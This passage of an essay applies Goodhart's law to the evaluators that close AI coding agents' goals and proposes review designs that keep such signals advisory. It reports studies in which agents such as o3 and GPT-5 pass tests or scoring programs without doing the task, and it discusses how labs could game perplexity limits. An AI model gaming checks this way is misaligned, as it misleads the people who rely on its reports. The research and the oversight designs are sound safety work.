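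El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of differences between the measure and the goal. When large differences are common enough, selecting harder on the measure becomes either useless, which they call the weak form of Goodhart's law, or harmful, the strong form. The fault in the table produces the weak form, but it would produce the strong form if faulty attempts were also worse than average. A team deciding whether to trust a high score should therefore look for rare, large errors in its pipeline, because the average error won't reveal them.

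*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured such a decline in language models. The experiments treated one model's scores as the truth and trained other models to imitate them. When the researchers picked answers by an imitation's scores, the true score rose at first and then, with the weaker imitations, fell. The true score roughly followed d(α − βd), where d measures how far selection has moved the answers from the original model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the imitation. It peaks at d = α/(2β), and selecting harder after that makes the answers worse. The imitation's own score keeps rising past this peak, so a team can't detect the peak from that score alone.

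### Effort goes where the measure is

A measure can also stay accurate while the rest of the job suffers. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, a worker divides her effort among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure, and more effort on one task makes effort on the others harder for her. A bonus for a measurable task gets more of that task done and draws effort away from the others. They discuss teachers whose pay depends on test scores and who may therefore neglect to encourage curiosity and creative thinking.

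Suppose a worker willingly gives ten hours, split evenly between a task her employer can measure and one he can't. If the job's value is the hours on one task multiplied by the hours on the other, it is 5 × 5, or 25. A bonus on the measurable task persuades her to work twelve hours, but she now spends ten on that task and two on the other. The value falls to 20, although she is working more and the measured output has doubled. Holmström and Milgrom show that when the unmeasured task is essential and the worker would do a reasonable amount of both anyway, it can be best to pay no bonus.

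An agent has a limited number of turns and tokens, so one requirement can crowd out another in the same way. Trail of Bits saw this when it audited zlib, a widely used compression library, with Codex. The agent kept returning to the parts of the code it had found first. When the engineers added a requirement to cover more of the code, the agent focused on coverage and neglected finding bugs. They got much better results by having Codex identify the five most promising areas, giving each its own goal, and adding one open-ended run to cover the rest. Holmström and Milgrom also recommend putting tasks that are easy to measure in one job and tasks that are hard to measure in another. Trail of Bits was reporting its engineers' experience rather than an experiment, but the remedy is easy to try.

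According to *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell formalised the intuition that omitting some of what people want from a machine's goal can be catastrophic once the machine uses its resources optimally. A coding agent is far from that extreme, but if the condition for a faster checkout page doesn't mention memory or readability, a more capable agent will find more ways to sacrifice them for speed.

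### Forty chances to be wrong

The evaluator in Claude Code judges the goal after each turn, and the loop stops at the first "met", so even a small error rate can matter over many turns. Suppose the evaluator wrongly returns "met" on 2 per cent of its checks of an unfinished goal, and that its errors are independent. Over 40 such checks, the chance that it wrongly closes the goal is 1 − 0.98^40, or about 55 per cent. To reduce that chance to 5 per cent, the evaluator would have to make only about one mistake in 780 checks.

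A wrong "not yet met" does much less harm than a wrong "met", which ends the checking so that nothing in the loop can correct it. After a wrong "not yet met", the agent takes another turn and the evaluator checks again.

Most goals are eventually finished, so how quickly the agent finishes them also matters. The next table assumes that the evaluator always recognises finished work and that, when it checks unfinished work, it wrongly calls it finished 2 per cent of the time.

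| Chance that any one turn finishes the goal | Share of closures that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 10% | 15% |
| 5% | 28% |
| 2% | 49% |

The evaluator is equally good in every row, but on hard goals it checks many more times before the work is done, so more of its closures are mistakes. This is another reason to keep separate records for quick fixes and large migrations.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent, since the evaluator reads the same condition and much of the same conversation at every check. Suppose one goal in ten is worded in a way that leads the evaluator to return a false "met" on 20 per cent of checks, and it never errs on the rest. Its average error rate is still 2 per cent, but a false closure within 40 turns is almost certain for the badly worded goals, so the chance across all goals is now about 10 per cent. If the evaluator instead misjudges one goal in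 50 at every check and never errs on the others, the chance is 2 per cent however long the runs last.

Correlated errors make the 55 per cent figure too pessimistic, but they also make rechecking less effective. Suppose the software ran the evaluator again after every "met" and closed the goal only if both verdicts agreed. If the errors were independent, under 2 per cent of 40-turn runs would end in a false closure. If the second check repeated the first one's mistake half the time, 33 per cent would. This is a good reason to use a different model, or better still a different kind of check, the second time.

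The error rate may also rise during a run, because Anthropic designed the loop to pass each of the evaluator's reasons back to the agent as guidance. If the reason is that the conversation contains no evidence that billing works, the agent can respond by testing billing or by stating more firmly that it works, and the evaluator's only input is the conversation. If the error rate starts at 2 per cent and rises by a fifth of a percentage point each turn (an invented rate), it reaches almost 10 per cent by turn 40, and the chance of a false closure by then is 91 per cent. The reasons may well do more good than harm, though, by pointing the agent to work it has missed. Much depends on whether the agent can pass the evaluation more easily by doing the work or by describing it.

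Users can limit the number of checks by adding a clause to the condition such as "or stop after 20 turns", as Anthropic suggests. If errors are independent, this would cut the chance of a false closure from 55 to 33 per cent. Claude Code also displays how many turns it has evaluated, so an engineer can be more suspicious of a goal that closed after 38 checks than of one that closed after two. However, the count restarts when someone resumes a saved session, so it can understate the total number of checks.

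### Passing the tests and doing the work

METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied how closely automatic scores match good work in practice. It asked four open-source maintainers, who decide what goes into a project's code, to review 296 changes written by AI agents. The changes were answers to problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that is built from real issues in open-source projects and grades each answer with automated tests. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or an AI had written a change.

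Maintainers rejected many of the agents' changes that had passed the automated tests. Because maintainers also disagree about human work, METR had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and they approved only 68 per cent. METR scaled the agents' results to account for this. Even then, the maintainers' approval rate was on average 24 percentage points below the automated score, and they would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

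Their reasons varied in seriousness. Some changes were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests were not meant to detect. Others broke different parts of the code or didn't solve the problem, and a rule that closed goals when tests passed would have closed those by mistake. METR warns against treating the gap as a limit on what agents can do, since the agents had one attempt each and no feedback, and better instructions might fix many of the faults. The maintainers also worked without their usual automated tools, and the newest model in the study dates from September 2025.

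An earlier, smaller METR comparison, from 2025, covered 18 harder tasks and one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and METR's own staff reviewed the code. The agent passed the tests on 38 per cent of the tasks, but none of its work was ready to merge as it stood.

Both comparisons measure how far tests fall short to begin with, not whether they get worse when more depends on them. If developers were training models towards such tests at the expense of real quality, the gap between test scores and quality should widen over time. The 2026 study doesn't settle whether it does. The maintainers' approval rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic score, but METR calls this weak evidence. When METR counted only models that led the field at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

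Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI notes that tests taken from a project's history are sometimes too strict, because a programmer wrote them to check one particular change and not every valid solution. METR's maintainers reviewed a small set of changes that had failed and found that the tests had rejected valid work in only one issue out of 27. In that benchmark, at least, it was much safer to act on a verdict of "not yet met" than on "met".

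Model judges make errors too. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, had experts review 1,302 records of agents carrying out tasks on websites, and compared their verdicts with those of 12 judges. No judge was best on every kind of task. Even the most precise judge was right only about 70 per cent of the time when it called a task successful. The benchmarks' fixed rules, by contrast, often failed work that the experts accepted. Judges have improved since, so the 70 per cent figure is a poor estimate for a current evaluator, but a team that hasn't measured its own evaluator has no grounds for assuming 98 per cent.

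Agents also sometimes deliberately satisfy a measure without doing the task. METR reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's model o3 did this in 39 of 128 runs (30 per cent) on one set of research problems, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7 per cent) on a broader set of tasks. The agent could read the exact scoring program for the research problems, but often had only a general description of the scoring for the broader set. The tasks differed in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

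Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) came closer to doing so in *ImpossibleBench*. They altered coding tasks to make the tests contradict the written instructions, so an agent could pass only by departing from the instructions. GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the time on one version, but the rate fell almost to zero when the researchers hid the tests. Both studies used models from 2025, and newer ones may behave better or worse. Whatever the exact rate, an agent that can see the whole measure can aim at it, as it can when the test suite is in its own working folder.

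### Should perplexity set the limit?

In November 2026 the leading AI companies began an argument about Goodhart's law on a much larger scale. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) proposed *perplexity* as a shared measure of how capable AI models have become. Perplexity reflects how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. At each token, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next ones. The *loss* is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, and perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2.

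Developers can measure this after *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge amount of text. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Pachocki favours it because a single number covers a broad range of abilities, doesn't reach a ceiling as ordinary benchmarks do, and gives warning of a new ability before anyone has tested for it. He also proposed using perplexity, with other measurements, to set "common limits" that developers would commit not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI then called for labs to agree on such limits, with safeguards before each step up.

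The limits could soon matter. OpenAI's figure is the logarithm of perplexity on a sample of the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that it has been falling by about 0.156 a year since early 2026, seven times faster than before. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's best unreleased model was at 0.732 in November, so at the recent pace a successor would reach 0.70 about two and a half months later.

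Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most basic is that loss misses everything a model learns in the second stage, *reinforcement learning*, which trains the model on tasks with rewards. OpenAI's own models illustrate this. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

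| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through the more capable o3.

Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game, because a lab near the limit could adjust its training to make the figure look worse without making the finished product worse. 机器之心 stresses that a lab would lose almost nothing by doing this, since customers don't pay for pretraining loss. To look weaker on an index of finished abilities, a lab would have to sell a worse product or misreport its results, which auditors could more easily catch. At OpenAI's recent pace, making the figure look even 0.01 worse would gain a lab a little over three weeks, and 0.05 nearly four months.

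The remaining drawback is that a limit on the measured stage of training would push labs to put more effort into the unmeasured one, much like Holmström and Milgrom's result in reverse. Kaplan considers heavy reinforcement learning the riskier route, because any flaw in how it rewards a model can teach the model to chase scores. The evidence is Anthropic's comparison of four models that had gone through its later training together. An automated audit found less misaligned behaviour the larger and stronger the pretrained model was, with scores falling from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. Four models is a small sample, and Kaplan concedes that the largest was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested.

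Other researchers disagree about how easy the measure would be to game. David Manheim, who helped define the four types of Goodhart failure, responded to the proposal in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), writing as Davidmanheim. He thinks perplexity is harder to game than most plausible alternatives, although a lab could trivially sabotage its own result on a known dataset. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on the same post, considers it very easy to game. Manheim also objected that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a simple comparison per token would place them closer to any fixed limit. OpenAI staff answered that they weren't making a specific proposal and that adjusting for this was not hard. The difference in tokens does give Anthropic a commercial reason to resist the measure, but the figures in the table come largely from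 OpenAI's own curve, and they are evidence against a limit based on loss alone regardless of who cites them.

No lab has yet had to obey a limit on perplexity, so the gaming is still a prediction. Pachocki's limits would also draw on other measurements, and Kaplan welcomes the publication of loss figures and has published Anthropic's own. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Kaplan would add a measure of finished abilities, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research, and would have outside auditors inside the labs verify the results. Both therefore want perplexity as advice, but they disagree about how much authority it should have.

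Kaplan's point about cost also applies to ordinary goals. An agent that can edit the tests used to judge it can change the result with almost no effort. If the signal is a page's response time, which another system measures on real customers' visits, the agent has fewer ways to improve it without improving the page. A team deciding whether to let a signal close goals could start by asking how easily an agent could change the signal without doing the work.

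### Advisory metrics are targets too

People act on advisory metrics, so an agent or a company has reason to game them too. Campbell's law applies to any indicator that people use in decisions, whether or not a machine makes the final decision. If an advisory metric is no safer than one that decides, a team gains nothing by keeping the decision for itself.

This objection is largely right about the agent's behaviour. The agents in METR's and Zhong's experiments were working towards a score, and neither study varied whether a person or a program would act on it. An engineer who tells an agent to make every test pass has turned the tests into a target, even if she closes the goal herself.

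Whether the signal advises or decides makes a difference after it has gone wrong. In the 40-turn example, suppose a person must confirm each "met" and the run continues if she refuses. If she spots one false completion in seven, the chance that an unfinished goal closes within 40 turns falls only from 55 to 50 per cent. If she spots nine in ten, it falls to about 8 per cent. An advisory signal therefore limits the damage from gaming only if the reviewer checks more than the transcript.

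An agent also has fewer chances to learn what will satisfy a human reviewer. The evaluator judges the work and gives a reason after every turn, while an engineer may look only once or twice and can decide on the spot to try a refund or open a random file. This advantage would shrink if the developer trained later agents on a large record of what engineers had approved, because the agents could learn what reviewers tend to accept, including the kinds of unfinished work they tend to miss.

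## Designs that keep a signal advisory

A signal stays advisory only while the people who read it check the work themselves and feel free to disagree with the signal. A team can design its goal record and reviews to encourage both. Most of these designs come from medicine, academic publishing and laboratory experiments, and few have been tested on people who supervise agents.

### A goal record for the migration

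Suppose the team writes four requirements for its TypeScript migration. The first two, which follow an example in OpenAI's documentation, are that the application compiles in strict mode, which turns on additional type checks, and that the code contains no explicit "any". The third is that the existing tests pass. The fourth is that refunds work as they did in the old application, but nobody has noticed that no test covers refunds.

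The agent finishes at 03:10, and an evaluator model returns "met". The software pauses the goal and fills in the record.

| Field | 03:10, when the run ends | 09:40, after the review |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence: compiles in strict mode | Compiler log, no errors | The same |
| Evidence: no explicit "any" | Search of the code, none found | The same |
| Evidence: existing tests pass | Test log, 1,240 of 1,240 | The same |
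| Evidence: refunds work as before | None | £40 refund paid out £0.40 |
| Score | 0.97, hidden | 0.97, visible |
| Proposed status | Complete (evaluator) | Complete (evaluator) |
| Actual status | Paused for review | Active |
| Changed by | Software | The engineer |

The engineer opens the record at 09:20. She sees the requirements, with links to the logs, but not the score or the proposed status. One requirement has no evidence, so she opens a test copy of the application and refunds a £40 order, and the customer receives only 40 pence. She enters "not complete" and writes down what happened. The software then shows her the score, 0.97, and the evaluator's proposed status. She is free to change her mind, but she doesn't, because the refund was still £39.60 short. She sets the goal back to active, and the agent takes her reason as guidance, fixes the refund code and adds a test for it. At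 the next review she repeats the refund, which works, and sets the status to "complete".

Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* suggests a similar migration as a suitable goal, with work continuing until everything compiles and the tests pass. Under that condition, Claude Code's evaluator could have closed the goal at 03:10. Codex's completion audit would have been more likely to catch the gap, but the working model performs that audit itself. The record here gives the evidence to a person instead.

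The empty row appears only because somebody wrote down the refund requirement. A team could catch some of the requirements it forgot by having the reviewer choose and make at least one check herself.

### Only a person writes the final status

In this record, the evaluator can write to the proposed status, but only a person's login can set the actual status to "complete" or "abandoned", so a mistaken verdict can't end the work before anyone has looked at it. The software may still pause the goal, which is easy to undo.

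The software has to enforce the rule that a signal is only advisory, because people often ignore instructions about how to use AI. The machine-learning conference ICML forbade some of its 2026 reviewers to use language models and allowed others to use them only for limited purposes. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5 per cent of the reviewers under the ban said they had used one anyway, and 36.5 per cent of those allowed limited use reported at least one forbidden use.

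Those figures also show a weakness in the "changed by" field. An engineer could paste the evidence into a chatbot and copy its answer, and the record would still give her name. QIP's *Policy for AI in Reviewing*, from a conference on quantum information, requires reviewers to disclose AI use in a field on the review form and verify any AI analysis they rely on. A goal record could include the same field, though people who break a rule may not admit it there.

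The main drawback is delay; the migration waited more than six hours for the engineer. A reviewer who makes more mistakes than the evaluator would also make the record less accurate. Nobody appears to have run an experiment comparing agents' goals closed under this rule with goals closed by software alone.

### Judging before seeing the score

The engineer judged the migration before she saw the score because an early number can distort a judgement even when it is meaningless. *Biasing Influence of ‘Mental Shortcuts’ on Diagnostic Decision-Making* describes an experiment in which radiologists received random figures as prior information about mammograms. Their first estimates closely followed the random figures, and they adjusted these to reach their final estimates. The final estimates had no detectable relationship with whether the patient had cancer.

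Judging first is one form of *cognitive forcing*, a design that makes people think before they can accept a recommendation. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested cognitive forcing with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75 per cent of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to click to see them, wait 30 seconds, or answer first and then decide whether to change their answer.

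| Share who picked the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| When the AI was right (calculated from the other rows) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but people with no AI still did much better on those questions. Overall, forcing made no significant difference. The last row suggests this is because it also made people rely less on the AI when it was right, an effect that *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also points out. Anyone who had accepted every suggestion would have picked the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time, more often than any of the groups did. The three forcing designs did about equally well, so the experiment doesn't favour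 judging first over the other two.

The benefit of forcing depends on how often the signal is wrong. Suppose an evaluator returns "met" for 100 goals and is right about 95 of them. If the rates in the table carried over, forcing would lead reviewers to catch about one more false completion but reject nearly five more finished goals. Forcing would still be worthwhile if closing an unfinished goal were ten times as harmful as leaving a finished one open, because it would prevent about twice as much harm as it caused. If both mistakes were equally harmful, forcing would do more harm than good.

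Later results are mixed:

- In two experiments with 264 and 210 participants, *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* gave people only part of an explanation, so that they had to work out the rest. They followed wrong suggestions less than people with no explanation did, but more than people with a full one.
- *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.
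- *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023), on eye doctors, cites a controlled trial by Sherbino and colleagues from 2014 whose title reports that forcing strategies were ineffective against bias in diagnosis.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to work with agents. The 214 participants reviewed an AI's plan and draft for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Before deciding, some answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, some about what would happen if a step changed, some about both, and some answered none. People who considered assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than those who considered changes, but neither group differed significantly from people who answered no questions. After adjusting for differences between participants and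 tasks, the assumptions group was less accurate than the group with no questions. Anyone who adds such questions to a goal review should therefore measure whether they help.

Judging first also has a risk. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists trusted an AI's recommendations more, and accepted them more often, when they matched their own judgement. An engineer who has already decided on "complete" may similarly treat a matching verdict as proof and a contrary one as the evaluator's mistake.

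In *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust*, radiologists assessed lung scans and then saw an AI's findings. They changed their advice on follow-up in only 12 of 140 assessments. Their confidence in the nodules they had found changed in 82 cases and rose in 75 of them. No group saw the AI's findings first, so the study can't show whether seeing them second made radiologists stick to their views. In the 2026 trial of doctors described earlier, AI improved diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second.

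The best reason to have reviewers judge a goal before they see the evaluator's result may be that it produces a record of independent judgments. A reviewer who has already seen "complete, 0.97" can't provide an independent check. With this record, the team can count how often reviewers and the evaluator disagree and investigate those goals further. The drawback is that every goal needs a full review, even when the evaluator was obviously right.

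### Evidence without a single number

The engineer would have learned nothing about refunds from a score of 0.97, and such a score can give her a reason to stop looking. A single figure also doesn't show which requirement lacks evidence. OpenAI recommends asking Codex for progress reports that name the current checkpoint, what it has verified, what remains and whether it is stuck, none of which has to be a number.

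*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) proposes that software should help people test their own hypotheses instead of explaining the machine's recommendation. For example, the engineer might suspect that refunds are broken and ask for the evidence for and against this. The evidence also has to be easy to check. *AI Watchdog* summarises five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced people's reliance on wrong advice only when checking the advice took less effort than doing the task. A link that opens the refund page in a test account would probably help more than three paragraphs about how the refund code works.

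The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) ran the largest trial of advice without a score, in academic publishing. It added one clearly labelled AI-written review to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review for its 2026 conference. According to AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025), the AI reviews would contain no scores, ratings or recommendations and would support each point with specifics, and people would make all decisions. Under AAAI's instructions, ordinary reviewers saw the AI review only after writing their own. The senior members who recommended which papers should go forward could see it as soon as it was ready.

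*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey with 5,834 responses. Respondents rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria, most clearly on spotting technical errors. They rated the AI reviews worse for dwelling on minor issues, making technical errors and giving unhelpful suggestions. The AI reviews were useful to 53.9 per cent of respondents and not useful to 20.2 per cent.

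Among reviewers and senior members, 46.6 per cent agreed that the AI review had found problems a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4 per cent agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. The review changed the evaluations of 13.8 per cent, by their own account, while 55.6 per cent said it had not changed theirs. So the advice seems to have stayed advisory, though we can't tell from the survey whether the changed evaluations were better. Participation was voluntary, and no group received AI reviews with scores, so we can't tell from the pilot what effect leaving the scores out had.

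Each review cost less than a dollar, but people still had to read them, and many complained about their length. If one person spent ten minutes on each review, reading them all would take about 3,800 hours. In a separate test, the system found 64 per cent of 783 errors planted in published papers, compared with 43 per cent for a single prompt to a language model. Someone who concluded that a paper was sound because the AI review didn't mention a problem would often have been wrong.

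AAAI's AI reviews for its 2027 conference still contain no ratings, and reviewers still see them only after submitting their own.

Other research published since the pilot gives some support to leaving scores out. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, studied papers submitted to another conference, ICLR 2026. Across all pairs of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper had the higher human score 82 per cent of the time and the higher score from AI-written reviews 71 per cent of the time. The comparison favours people, because human scores also influence which papers a conference accepts. But the AI scores were easy to manipulate. When a language model rewrote papers without improving the science, AI reviewers raised their scores by 0.45 points on average.

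Kim and colleagues ran a randomised trial at ICML 2026 that bears on the related question of whether AI help that stops short of a verdict affects decisions. Some reviewers had to work without language models, while others could use them to understand papers and polish their writing, but not to judge the papers. Acceptance rates were 27.0 per cent under the first policy and 26.5 per cent under the second, and average scores were almost identical. That suggests such help is fairly harmless, but so many reviewers broke the rules that the groups differed less in their use of language models than the organisers had intended.

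Leaving out the score deprives a reviewer of useful information when the score is accurate, for example if 97 per cent of the goals an evaluator scored at 0.97 were in fact finished. Revealing the score after she has judged, as in the worked record, avoids most of that loss. Nobody seems to have tested this approach on reviewers of agents' work.

### Reasons for agreeing as well as for overriding

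In the earlier example, where both kinds of mistake drew equal blame, reviewers who had to explain overrides would override the signal only once the chance that it was wrong reached 70 per cent, rather than 50. If they must also give an equally long reason for agreeing, the threshold returns to 50 per cent, because both choices then take the same extra effort.

Requiring a reason both for following the signal and for overriding it does not address unequal blame. When following a wrong score was easy to excuse, the reviewer who had to write a reason only for overriding never did so. If she had to write a reason for either choice, she would override the signal once she thought the chance that it was wrong was above 83 per cent. This is an improvement, but the threshold is still much too high for most releases.

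If reviewers spend two minutes writing up each of 14 reviews, that takes 28 minutes a day. Much of that time would be wasted if they typed "looks good" each time, so the form should ask what they checked and what happened, such as "refunded a £40 order and received £40". This proposal is based on how people respond to effort, and no experiment seems to have tried it on agents' goals.

### Planted false completions

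Mixing known false completions into a reviewer's ordinary work, as suggested earlier, also shows whether she is still paying attention. Even experts can do badly on such a test. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only 1 of 79 human reviews identified a flaw the researchers had inserted. Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands tested people supervising agents the same way, but as a one-off measurement rather than a routine part of their work.

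ICML hid instructions for language models in the papers and looked for signs of them in the reviews, to catch people who let a machine do their reviewing. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that 506 reviewers had broken rules they had agreed to, and that the conference rejected 497 papers as a result. The number of people who admitted in the survey to breaking the rules suggests that the check missed many others.

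The benchmark from the AAAI pilot shows a good way to make false completions. A language model made small damaging edits to published papers, and the researchers kept only the edited versions that still compiled. A team could take a sound migration, break one feature, and keep the result only if all the tests still pass. The team must make sure that the broken code can't reach customers if the reviewer approves the planted goal.

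If an engineer reviews ten goals a week and one in ten is a plant, the team needs 20 weeks to collect 20 results. Planting one in four shortens that to eight weeks but uses up a quarter of her reviews. Plants may also make reviewers more alert. That helps while the planting continues, but the measured rate would be too optimistic once it stopped.

### Few reviews, at the plan and at the end

To avoid wearing reviewers out, a team can ask for their judgement only twice per goal, once on the plan and once on the finished work. The main evidence for this is that, as described earlier, Claude Code's users reject far more plans than individual permission requests.

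A plan review before the run could have prevented the refund problem. If the plan had to name the evidence for each requirement, the refund row would have been empty on the first afternoon, and the agent could have written the missing test that night. OpenAI suggests starting with a plan when a goal is hard to define, or having Codex interview the user and draft the goal. People can miss errors in plans too, as the participants in Ghosh's experiment did, so the second review is still necessary.

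An engineer who spends ten minutes reviewing the plan and twenty reviewing the result could handle 14 goals in a seven-hour day. But nobody watches the agent between the two reviews, so if it takes a wrong turn in the first hour, the team may lose the whole night's work. Steps that are hard to undo need separate protection. No published trial appears to have randomly assigned agents' users to either two reviews or many.

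### Rules for promoting and demoting a signal

A team can decide in advance what evidence would justify letting a signal change a goal's status by itself, and what evidence would reverse that decision, so that the signal doesn't become decisive by habit.

Baumann and colleagues offer a useful model by setting two conditions for automating review: AI reviewers must preserve the variety of expert opinion and be hard to game. They found that current AI reviewers meet neither condition. They add that even if AI reviewers met both, a community would still have to decide who is accountable and how much oversight to give up.

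Adapted to goals, a promotion rule might require the following:

- *One state change at a time.* The team promotes the evaluator to mark small fixes "ready for review", for example, and not to close every goal.
- *An independent record.* Reviewers who haven't seen the verdicts judge a random sample of goals, and the evaluator's accuracy clears the threshold for that action with a margin for chance.
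- *A gaming test.* A model rewrites the agent's completion notes for some unfinished goals to make them more persuasive, without touching the code. If the evaluator now returns "met" more often, it stays advisory.
- *A named owner and an end date.* One person approves the promotion and answers for it, and it lapses unless somebody renews it.

Agreement between two evaluator models should count for little in this record. In Baumann's study, AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores, so two models may well make the same mistake.

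Demoting an evaluator should be quicker than promoting one, and software can do it automatically, because demotion only returns the decision to a person. Suppose the team inspects 20 random closures each month and demotes the evaluator if two or more are wrong. The table gives the chance of demotion in any one month.

| Share of closures that are sound | Chance of demotion |
|---|---|
| 98% | 6% |
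| 90% | 61% |
| 85% | 82% |

An evaluator that got much worse would probably lose its authority within two months. A good one would have about an even chance of being demoted needlessly at least once in a year, which would mean some extra reviews until the team rechecked the evaluator. The inspections would take nearly seven hours a month at twenty minutes each.

A new version of the agent or the evaluator, a change to the tests, or a new program that acts on the word "complete" should lead to demotion even if no errors have been found. A month without inspections should too, because the team would no longer know how accurate the evaluator is. All these rules are proposals. The statistics behind them are standard, but no team seems to have published results from using such rules to close agents' goals.
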